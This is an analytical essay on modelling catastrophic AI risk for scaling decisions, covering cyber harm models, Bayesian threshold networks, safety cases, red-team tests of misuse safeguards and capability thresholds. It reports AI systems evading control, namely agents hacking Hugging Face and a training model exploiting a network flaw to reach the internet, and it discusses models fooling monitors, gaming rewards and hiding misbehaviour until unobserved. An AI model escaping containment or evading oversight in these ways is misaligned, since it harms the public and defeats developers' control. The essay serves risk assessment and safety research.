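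The expected loss fell in the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would slow attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall seems to come from its uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the PERT example, narrowing the range from 5–40 actors to 8–14 lowers the mean from 14.2 to 10.3, although the most likely number is still 10. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

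In the ransomware scenario with human estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the model's and the experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The direction of the cyber results therefore deserves more trust than their size, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even the direction depends on elicited numbers, whose reliability is a problem for any harm model.

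### Starting from the AI system

The scenario method starts from known attacks, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system. The assessor works through a catalogue of the system's aspects in four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system is in a position to do), and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm could come from the system doing something well or badly, how the aspect interacts with others, and whether it is a bottleneck for some harm.

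The assessor then traces pathways in both directions, forward from the system's features and backward from the possible harms. The assessor also considers what might change a risk as it spreads, such as an adversary exploiting it. Each pathway gets a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood with the three-factor formula from the previous section. A ten-level matrix combines severity and likelihood into a risk level, and the assessor records the results in a report card, along with assumptions and uncertainties.

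The bands are deliberately coarse, and their scale spans orders of magnitude. This suits poor data, since two assessors who disagree by a factor of three may still choose the same band. But coarse bands can also hide changes. If one band covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a likelihood that rises from 2 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 stays inside it. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to know how much more dangerous the next model will be than the last.

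Murray and colleagues make a different criticism, that such a systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. But they concede that their own selection favours attacks that have been common in the past. This bias matters more when modelling an unprecedented catastrophe than when modelling next year's ransomware.

### A network for setting risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that developers or regulators could use to judge how close an AI system is to an intolerable level of risk. The modeller would break a threshold down into elements such as the attacker's skill, the novelty of the attack, and how much of it AI can automate. They would then turn these elements into variables, decide which ones influence which, and fill in the probabilities from tests, incident records and expert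 judgement. The resulting network would give the probability of the outcome that the threshold concerns, which the modeller could update as new evidence comes in.

In the invented network above, suppose a regulator treats a 10% chance of success as intolerable. The testers' report raised the estimate from 6.7% to 11.8%, so it would trigger the action the regulator had tied to that threshold, such as a pause in deployment.

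Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary data. An estimate of 30% with a weight of 10 counts as 3 successes in 10 imaginary trials. If testers then see 6 successes in 10 real trials, the combined estimate is 9 in 20, or 45%. With a weight of 40, it would be 18 in 50, or 36%. The method makes the expert's influence on the result explicit, but the weight depends on how confident the expert feels, and that confidence may be misplaced.

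Such a network can include defences as separate nodes, and analysts can use it to answer questions about any part of the system. The cyber report's networks are much more limited. Murray and colleagues built them to calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, and note that the networks cannot be used to work out, for example, the chance of success at one stage given success at another.

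Jackson and colleagues have so far illustrated their approach with AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. They expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized, each covering a few critical thresholds. A standard Bayesian network has no loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The two teams' proposals may be complementary. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at a workshop of 22 experts that the field will need several models. Determining whether a system has crossed a threshold is a different task from finding the most effective safeguard. Separate models can also be used to check one another, because two that give different expected losses may still rank the safeguards in the same order.

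### When steps depend on one another

Suppose an attack has three steps, and 30% of attackers can do each one. If these abilities are independent, the chance that an attacker can do all three is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. If the same 30% can do every step, the chance is 0.3, about eleven times as high.

Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, a quarter of attackers might be skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Each step would still have a 30% success rate overall, but 18.3% of attackers would complete all three. AI could link the steps in the same way, since an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, and this is rarely justified.

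The modeller can deal with this by asking for conditional probabilities. In the mixed group, an attacker who has completed the first step has a 70% chance of completing the second, and one who has completed both has an 87% chance of completing the third. Multiplying 0.3, 0.7 and 0.87 gives the correct 18.3%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. This gives the right product if nobody reaches a step without completing all the earlier ones, and if the experts realise that an attacker who has got that far is probably skilled.

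In a network, the modeller can represent the common cause by adding a node for skill with arrows to all three steps. If nobody can identify the common cause, the modeller can instead use a copula, a mathematical function that combines several distributions into a joint one. It leaves each distribution unchanged and adds a chosen degree of dependence. In the example, the probability is 0.027 with no dependence, 0.3 with complete dependence, and between the two for intermediate settings. Touzet and colleagues list copulas among the tools that AI risk modellers could use, and complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models to keep them simple.

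Copulas require additional estimates, because each pair of parameters may have a different correlation. With $n$ parameters there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Jackson and colleagues regard the effort of estimating these correlations as a strong argument for keeping models small. They add that the new estimates can add so much uncertainty that they defeat their purpose.

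Treating steps or routes as independent when they tend to succeed or fail together understates the risk if harm requires every step in a chain, but overstates it if any one of several routes is enough. For example, if an attacker has two routes that each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51% when they are independent and 30% when they always succeed or fail together.

Each expert's answers are also correlated across steps, because someone who thinks AI is very useful to attackers will tend to give high numbers throughout. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance of success, and another gives each 50%. Averaging their answers at each step gives 30% per step and a 2.7% chance of completing all three. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. For this reason, Murray and colleagues take all the values in one simulation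 run from the same expert. They do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they say one could expect more people to attack when attacks work better.

### Rare but very large losses

Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk. They recommend modelling such losses separately. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical sketch of how they might arise. Some parameter $\alpha$, which might be the computing power used in training, varies at random. While it is below a critical value $\alpha_c$, the AI system stays in a safe state and the loss $Y$ is zero. Above that value the system jumps to a different state, and the loss can be very large. No loss can then occur without a crossing, so for any positive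 amount $y$

$$P(Y > y) \le P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c)$$

Keeping the parameter safely below the critical value would therefore limit the chance of a catastrophe of any size. Perrier also claims that for very large losses the two probabilities are practically the same. The paper does not seem to establish this, because the claim requires the extra distance past the critical value to shrink as the loss grows, and in the paper's worked example that distance increases.

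The inequality holds either way, and a developer deciding how far to scale could use it if they had some idea of what $\alpha$ is and where its critical value lies. Perrier leaves open what $\alpha$ is and does not test the model on a real AI system.

### Loss of control as a chain of premises

Most of these methods suit misuse, where there are known kinds of attackers and records of past attacks. They are harder to apply to a model that escapes human control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such scenarios have no baseline without AI, and Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps an example pathway for each in a flowchart, without probabilities. A simple chain of steps would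 misrepresent some pathways because, as Chin notes, minor failures can interact and feed back on one another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did put numbers on a chain, in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith divided the catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
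| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

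The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

A common objection is that long chains push the product too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Six premises at a seemingly generous 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%. People may hesitate to go much higher than 80%, even when the earlier premises make a later one almost certain. They may also fail to imagine the situation in which the later premise applies. For example, if misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, efforts to control AI would have gone badly wrong, and a complete loss of control would be more likely than it seems today. A chain also describes only one route to a catastrophe that might come about in other ways.

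Most of this criticism concerns how people fill in the chain, and a defender can reply that the method itself is sound. Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, so splitting a premise in two does not lower the result if the numbers are right. One way to check for bias is to merge premises. Carlsmith's first two premises have a joint probability of 52%. Someone who accepts both numbers but would give the merged premise 70% has found an inconsistency and can look for its source. It also helps to build a second chain of everything that has to go right for people to stay in control, since the same bias would then make safety look too unlikely. The objection that the chain leaves out other routes to harm still stands, but those routes can be added to the model.

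The reply seems right about the method, but it does little to support the figure of 5%. Raising just the two 40% premises to 55% brings the product to nearly 10%, and there is little evidence to favour either figure. The chain is more useful for showing two people with very different final estimates which premise they disagree about.

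## The view that a structured safety argument can do without a full harm model

Showing that one of the six premises in Carlsmith's chain is false is enough to rule out the catastrophe it describes, even without good estimates for the other five. Many researchers who work on safety cases want to use the same logic. If a developer can show that every pathway to some harm includes a particular step, and that its model can't supply that step or a safeguard blocks it, the developer doesn't have to trace the rest of each pathway or give it a probability.

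Let $N$ be the necessary step and $H$ the harm. If the harm never happens without the step, then

$$P(H) \le P(N)$$

The stolen-weights example in the previous section shows how much work this can save. Burglars and dishonest insiders both needed the alarm to fail, so a company that could prove its alarm never fails would not have to estimate how many of either there are. But the proof is no use against a thief who copies the weights from a backup that the alarm doesn't cover. Allowing for such routes, the bound becomes

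$$P(H) \le P(N) + P(H \text{ without } N)$$

and no amount of testing the alarm lowers the last term. The developer can skip most of the harm model, but still has to defend one causal claim, that no route to the harm bypasses the blocked step.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a procedure for building a whole safety case. They modelled it on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system's parts, asking how each could fail and what would follow. It has six steps:

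1. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the AI models, the other software and the people involved, and the setting they will work in.
2. It replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who may retrain the model will keep to the terms of service.
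4. It divides the system into smaller units, such as one AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it.
5. It looks for ways in which each unit could cause one of the listed outcomes alone, and argues that the probability is acceptably low.
6. It does the same for units acting together.

This approach still requires some causal modelling. In the second, fifth and sixth steps, the developer has to think of ways for things to go wrong, which is how one starts a harm model. But the developer doesn't have to trace the pathway all the way to harm. If the outcome to rule out is that the weights leave the servers, the developer need not ask what a thief would do with them. That is cautious and takes much less work, but it is less useful for scaling decisions, because a developer who has treated every theft as equally unacceptable can't say how much worse it would be to lose the weights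 of the next model than those of the present one.

Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment, though they think developers could adapt the procedure to decisions about whether to continue training. They suggest, for example, a 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe during the period the safety case covers. A developer can assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities, but the procedure also works without numbers.

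There are four kinds of argument for the last two steps. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the outcome even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the AI might cause the outcome there, but that monitoring and other restrictions prevent it from doing so. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as AI becomes more powerful. They also rate sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none gets full marks on all three.

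The inability argument relies on the claim about bypasses. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists strategies that users or the AI could pursue to cause the outcome. It then designs proxy tasks so that an AI that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer trains the AI specifically to do the tasks and finds that it still fails. To conclude that the AI is safe, the developer needs three more claims: that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the AI will not acquire the ability later, and that the red team is about as good as its opponents at thinking of strategies.

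Clymer and colleagues single out the last claim as hard to justify. Users may combine a model with other software that makes it more capable, and a red team is unlikely to find the best combination. So they ask only that the team be "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors, and suggest that the developer watch for improvements in such software and reassess. This weaker requirement is sensible, since a route to harm that nobody finds does no damage, but it works better for misuse than for loss of control. When the opponent is the AI itself, the red team has to keep up with a model that scaling is meant to improve.

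A trustworthiness argument needs the least knowledge of pathways. If a model follows its developer's rules in every situation, and the rules forbid anything catastrophic, nobody has to list the situations. But the evidence for such a claim is thin. Clymer and colleagues discuss rare inputs that make a model misbehave badly and that testers never try. By the rule used earlier for clean records, a model that passes 100,000 tests without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000. At that rate, it would fail 30 times a day if it handled a million requests daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they would not if users tried harder than testers to get round the safeguards, or if the model were waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling out such waiting, or finding out what the model itself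 considers harmful, will probably require fundamental research advances.

### A cyber case from top claim to test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. Their top-level cyber claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They deliberately use a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. They also assume that someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. A developer could therefore complete the template without the weighing of gains and harms that the first forum commenter wanted.

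Under the top claim, the template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer identifies several risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The developer picks the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that an AI system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything worse. The developer then turns each risk model into testable tasks, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system. The AI's performance is measured with automated tests, automated tests overseen by people, or trials with human participants. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the system passes if it does not enable a technical non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

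Each choice along the way depends on an assumption about what causes harm:

| Choice | Example | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A technical non-expert | Nobody else would gain enough from the AI to add much risk |
| Attack and target | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | An AI that can't help with this can't help with harder attacks |
| Proxy task | Capture-the-flag exercises | An attacker who can't do the exercises can't do the real attack |
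| Test | The non-expert stays below apprentice level | Attackers won't get more out of the AI than the testers did |

The second assumption looks the most doubtful. People usually learn easy skills before hard ones, but an AI may not. It might be bad at running a simple attack from start to finish but very good at finding flaws in code, which would help an expert a great deal and a novice hardly at all. The test also measures only how skilled the AI makes an attacker. In the previous section's invented three-step attack, half of the rise in losses came from more attackers each making more attempts. So an AI that saved criminals time without making them more skilled could pass the test and still raise losses.

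Goemans and colleagues state these assumptions openly. Whenever the developer splits a claim into parts, or swaps it for one that is easier to test, the template adds a side-claim that the list is comprehensive or that the tasks are representative, and the developer has to support it. Goemans and colleagues took their risk models mainly from earlier research and from advice by the UK AI Safety Institute. So the template does rest on causal models, but they are short sketches that run from the AI to a successful attack and stop before the damage. A reader can see where the developer has assumed something about causes, but not the full causal account that would make the assumption believable.

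Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer instead offers evidence that it will monitor for them after deployment, revise the safety case if it finds one, and respond effectively. This works only if the attack develops slowly enough for a response and the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once others have copied the weights. Monitoring after deployment also comes too late to inform a decision about training.

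Two later events have weakened the template's position. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The template treats cyber risk and loss of control as separate fields, each with its own safety case, but this incident involved both. In August, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous cyber skills, and has to rely on its safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

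### When the safeguards carry the argument

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start from that position in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They describe a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could meaningfully help someone cause a large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a numerical threshold. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and payments to people who report ways around the protections.

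Experts first choose a set of harmful requests to represent the pathway. Members of a red team then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has succeeded with after a given number of hours. The team's accounts stay open during the main test, but each time the system would have banned someone, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account, which another red team has measured. The result is a curve showing how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards.

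That curve goes into a small uplift model, along with survey answers from experts and the results of capability tests. The model has two main parts. One is the chance that a novice succeeds after spending a given time on an attack, and the other is how much time novices are willing to spend. The expected number of successes is

$$\sum_i n_i \, s(t_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts by people willing to spend time $t_i$, and $s(t_i)$ is their chance of success. The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The output is the difference, which is the risk that the assistant adds.

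Suppose getting around the safeguards takes five months. Someone willing to spend six months would then have one month left for the attack itself.

| Time a novice will spend | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 months | 15 | 0.2% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 24 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 9% |
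| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0.525 |

The safeguards cut the number of successful attacks the assistant adds each year from 1.37 to about 0.4, a reduction of roughly 70%. Nearly nine tenths of the remaining added risk comes from the five most patient people. If the experts had guessed that there were ten such people instead of five, and 75 impatient ones, the added risk would have been almost twice as large, and no test of the safeguards can show which guess is right.

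Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues deal with such uncertainty by requiring the developer to be cautious. The red team must be more competent, on average, than a novice attacker and have at least comparable resources. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones in use, and the uplift model must estimate the risk conservatively. The developer must also estimate an upper limit on the risk over the following month in case the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the example, a method of evasion that anyone could copy would add about 0.11 successes in a month. They describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to react. This caution gives a single upper estimate, which is easier to compare with a threshold than a range, but somebody still has to show that each input is cautious. For the number of patient attackers, the evidence would have to come from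 the history of crime and terrorism.

This safety case contains a harm model, although a compressed one. It combines obtaining materials, doing the work and avoiding the police into a single curve that relates time to success. The developer avoids modelling anything outside the chosen pathway by claiming, near the top of the argument, that the assistant can pose risks of this class only by helping novices along that pathway. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The calculation therefore leaves out experts and well-funded groups, and a developer could justify that only after examining what the assistant would do for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring structured ways to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of the remaining risk. If that work succeeds, safety cases and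 harm models will become more alike.

### OpenAI's training pauses and its proposal

None of these examples deals with a training run. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases came out of its experience in the summer and autumn of 2026, when it had to decide whether to continue several training runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behave. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's cyber skills. It published no estimate of the risk from continuing. During the pause it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring,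 which it estimates takes up about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in a network setting to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

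These pauses are fairly good evidence for the view in this section. A developer can see without a causal model of catastrophe that a contained model has reached the internet, that a claim the developer relied on is therefore false, and that the run should stop. Knowing when to restart is harder, because closing one gap doesn't show that the next one is harmless. To judge that, the developer has to consider what a model could do once it got out.

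OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, between the escape and the end of the pause. A detailed account in the Chinese financial press, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes documentation that a team must complete before it starts or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. The documents cover three layers of protection:

- Alignment training: the team finds and repairs faulty training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises when someone is testing it.
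- Containment: the team hardens the closed environment and keeps attacking it to find gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants teams to use saved versions of the models in training for these attacks.
- Monitoring: the team runs detectors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

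A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the documents can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a flaw that would undermine the case.

Neither account mentions a requirement for a harm model, and none of the headings that thezvi lists from the guidelines mentions one. The closest things to such a requirement are the dissent and the heading "Residual risk completeness", under which thezvi worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning that a team will list the problems it knows about and treat the list as complete. Thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

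The three layers still imply a rough causal model, in which harm during training requires an AI that tries to do something it shouldn't, a gap in the containment, and a monitor that misses the attempt or catches it too late. If each of these has a 10% chance and they are independent, harm follows in one run in a thousand. But an AI clever enough to find the gap may also be able to fool the monitor, so the figure could be far higher. A reader can't tell from the list of layers how far OpenAI has allowed for this.

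The guidelines also cover less than a scaling decision must consider. The Indian Express reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude the use of models inside or outside the company. A training run could stay fully contained and still produce a model that does great harm a year after release. Of the examples in this section, OpenAI's proposal is the closest to a real scaling decision, and it leaves the most causal reasoning unstated.

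OpenAI went further on 18 November, when it announced that it had introduced safety cases, saying that it relies more on containment and monitoring during training because it is less certain then of a model's alignment. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for evidence to refute them, and together they cover one hazard from its origin to its detection, but not what would follow if a model succeeded. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve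 human control* (2026), the company proposed that every developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

### Who looks for evidence against safety

Leveson warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is unsafe. Her warning applies with some force to a company that has already paid for a training run. Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the point and try to build opposition into the process. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, in effect putting each AI system on trial, and that auditors keep checking after approval whether the safety case still holds. OpenAI's dissents serve the same purpose inside the company.

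An outsider is likely to be a better critic than a colleague who depends on the same senior leaders. But the arrangement with Apollo leaves OpenAI some control over what the public learns. Apollo may publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence behind them. In thezvi's view, the arrangement is also weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

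A critic can attack a safety case by pointing to a weak test or a doubtful claim, but the most convincing way to argue that a system is dangerous is to describe how it would cause harm. A good risk case would therefore contain a harm model, which is a further difficulty for people who hope to avoid harm models altogether. Including an opposing risk case answers much of Leveson's objection. It also brings back the work that the structured argument was supposed to save, but gives that work to people with less reason to stop early.

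### Hazards that nobody has listed

Safety engineers have raised other criticisms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Engineers in older industries can look for hazards in one design and one setting, but a general-purpose AI model has no single design or setting to examine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

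The examples in this section support this point to different degrees. Goemans and colleagues take their hazards from earlier research and expert advice, Clymer and colleagues rely on what a red team can think of, and OpenAI's monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. All three are reasonable starting points, but none is a systematic search for hazards, and a structured argument may look just as orderly with a poor list of hazards as with a good one.

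One reply is that developers can check whether their list of major risks is complete. Goemans and colleagues suggest doing this with standard methods of hazard analysis, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson helped to develop. Another reply is that nobody should expect full safety cases yet. Goemans and colleagues think a case covering all of a frontier model's risks isn't feasible today, and offer their template as one part of a future one. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that people should not expect safety case sketches from 2024 to be high-confidence. It was also unsure how much structure is appropriate, since most of the crucial details depend on scientific debate about experiments. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a summary of expert opinion, reports that some safety cases are possible but that comprehensive ones are unlikely for at least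 four years.

These replies are fair to the researchers, who are open about how early their work is. But the replies don't help a developer who has to decide about a training run now. A safety case for one kind of cyberattack can be sound within its scope, but the next model will also have other abilities that the case doesn't cover.

### How confidence shrinks as claims multiply

Even if the list of hazards is complete, a long argument can be weak when each part of it looks strong. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, they are independent, and a reviewer is 99% confident in each. The reviewer's confidence that all ten hold should be

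$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

That leaves nearly a one in ten chance that something in the argument is wrong. The combined confidence can be higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, but it can't exceed 99%. It also can't fall below 90%, because the chances of error add up to at most 10%. To support Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1% in this way, the reviewer would need 99.99% confidence in each of the ten claims. For Buhl and colleagues' example limit of one in ten million, the chance of error in each claim would have to be about one in 100 million, which is far lower than any test of an AI system can establish.

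A developer could offer two arguments, either of which would be enough. Suppose each rests on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. Each argument then has about a 90% chance of being sound, and if their failures are independent, both fail about 0.9% of the time. Real arguments usually share something, though, such as the same red team. If the two arguments have one of their ten claims in common, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.7%.

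A stronger reply is that a claim in the argument can be false while the system remains safe, perhaps because no attacker notices the flaw or because another safeguard happens to work. If the chance of a catastrophe when the argument fails is one in a thousand, then a one in ten chance of failure adds about one in ten thousand to the risk, which is well within the 0.1% limit. I don't think we should be confident in the one in a thousand figure without evidence, but the arithmetic is correct, and it shows why a safety case can be useful even when nobody is sure of every step. However, that figure is the probability that harm follows once the protections have failed, so a developer has to trace what would happen next to estimate it.

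## The view that capability thresholds and risk reports should guide scaling

Supporters of conditional commitments think a developer can make sound scaling decisions by testing for dangerous abilities named in advance, and stopping or adding safeguards when a model has one. They think the developer doesn't need to know how likely harm is once its protections fail.

### Commitments tied to test results

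Hubinger's 2023 post defends this approach by distinguishing two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried. A safety evaluation measures when it would try. Hubinger thought that developers could already run the first kind but not the second, so the plan starts with capability evaluations. A model that can't do anything catastrophic is safe whatever it would try to do, so the developer can keep scaling. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to stop until it can show that the model won't use that ability. Hubinger conceded that nobody yet knew how to show this.

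None of this requires a forecast of how a catastrophe would unfold. A developer that stops when its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't have to know who would misuse the model or how many people would die. Hubinger also argued that governments and companies can act on such commitments more easily than on a general call for a pause, because the commitments state when the pause begins and what would end it.

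Several commenters objected that the test may come too late, since a sufficiently capable model could do harm before anyone has tested it. A buffer is meant to prevent this. The developer uses a warning test that models pass well before they become dangerous. Suppose the dangerous ability appears at a training scale $D$ and the warning ability at $D/b$, and the developer tests each time the scale has grown by a factor of $k$. A test is certain to fall between the warning and the danger only if

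$$b \ge k$$

With a buffer of 6 and a test at every fourfold increase, the developer always gets a warning in time. If the ability develops faster than expected, so that the true buffer is only 3, the developer misses the warning about a fifth of the time (assuming $D$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale).

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, included a sixfold buffer. A year later, the company disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. A conditional commitment therefore still requires a forecast of capabilities, even though it avoids forecasting harm.

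### Where a threshold comes from

Someone also has to decide which abilities to test for and how much of each is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits on training compute, capabilities and risk, any of which could trigger extra safety measures. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only to identify models that need a closer look. Capabilities are a better proxy. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by stating how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. US aviation has such a threshold, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours.

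Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a company that has stated its limit beforehand can't easily persuade itself later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company with a limit to meet has an incentive to produce low estimates. The researchers therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly.

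The step from a risk threshold to a capability threshold requires a harm model, as Koessler and colleagues say openly. An invented example shows why. Suppose people make 20 attempts a year at some kind of attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century. Experts estimate how the chance of success rises with the model's score on a laboratory test:

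| Test score | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attacks added per year, no safeguards | Attacks added per year, safeguards stop 90% of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.12% | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 60 | 0.20% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.50% | 0.08 | 0.008 |

A score of 40 is the highest in the table that stays within the limit without safeguards, and even 80 is acceptable with them. The developer therefore commits to adding safeguards that stop 90% of misuse if a model scores above 40. But if there are 60 attempts a year instead of 20, a score of 40 adds 0.012 attacks, so the threshold has to drop to 20. Developers can't learn the number of attempts by testing the model. A developer that adopts a threshold of 40 without any such calculation is still assuming something about attackers, and outsiders can't see what it is.

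Meta has published part of this reasoning in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios for each, and maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce" them. One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows best security practice. In the threat scenario, AI carries out the whole operation, for instance to hold the company to ransom. Meta then lists example capabilities that would make the scenario possible. Meta therefore chooses what to test for based on its harm model, which has pathways but no published probabilities.

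### How developers' frameworks score

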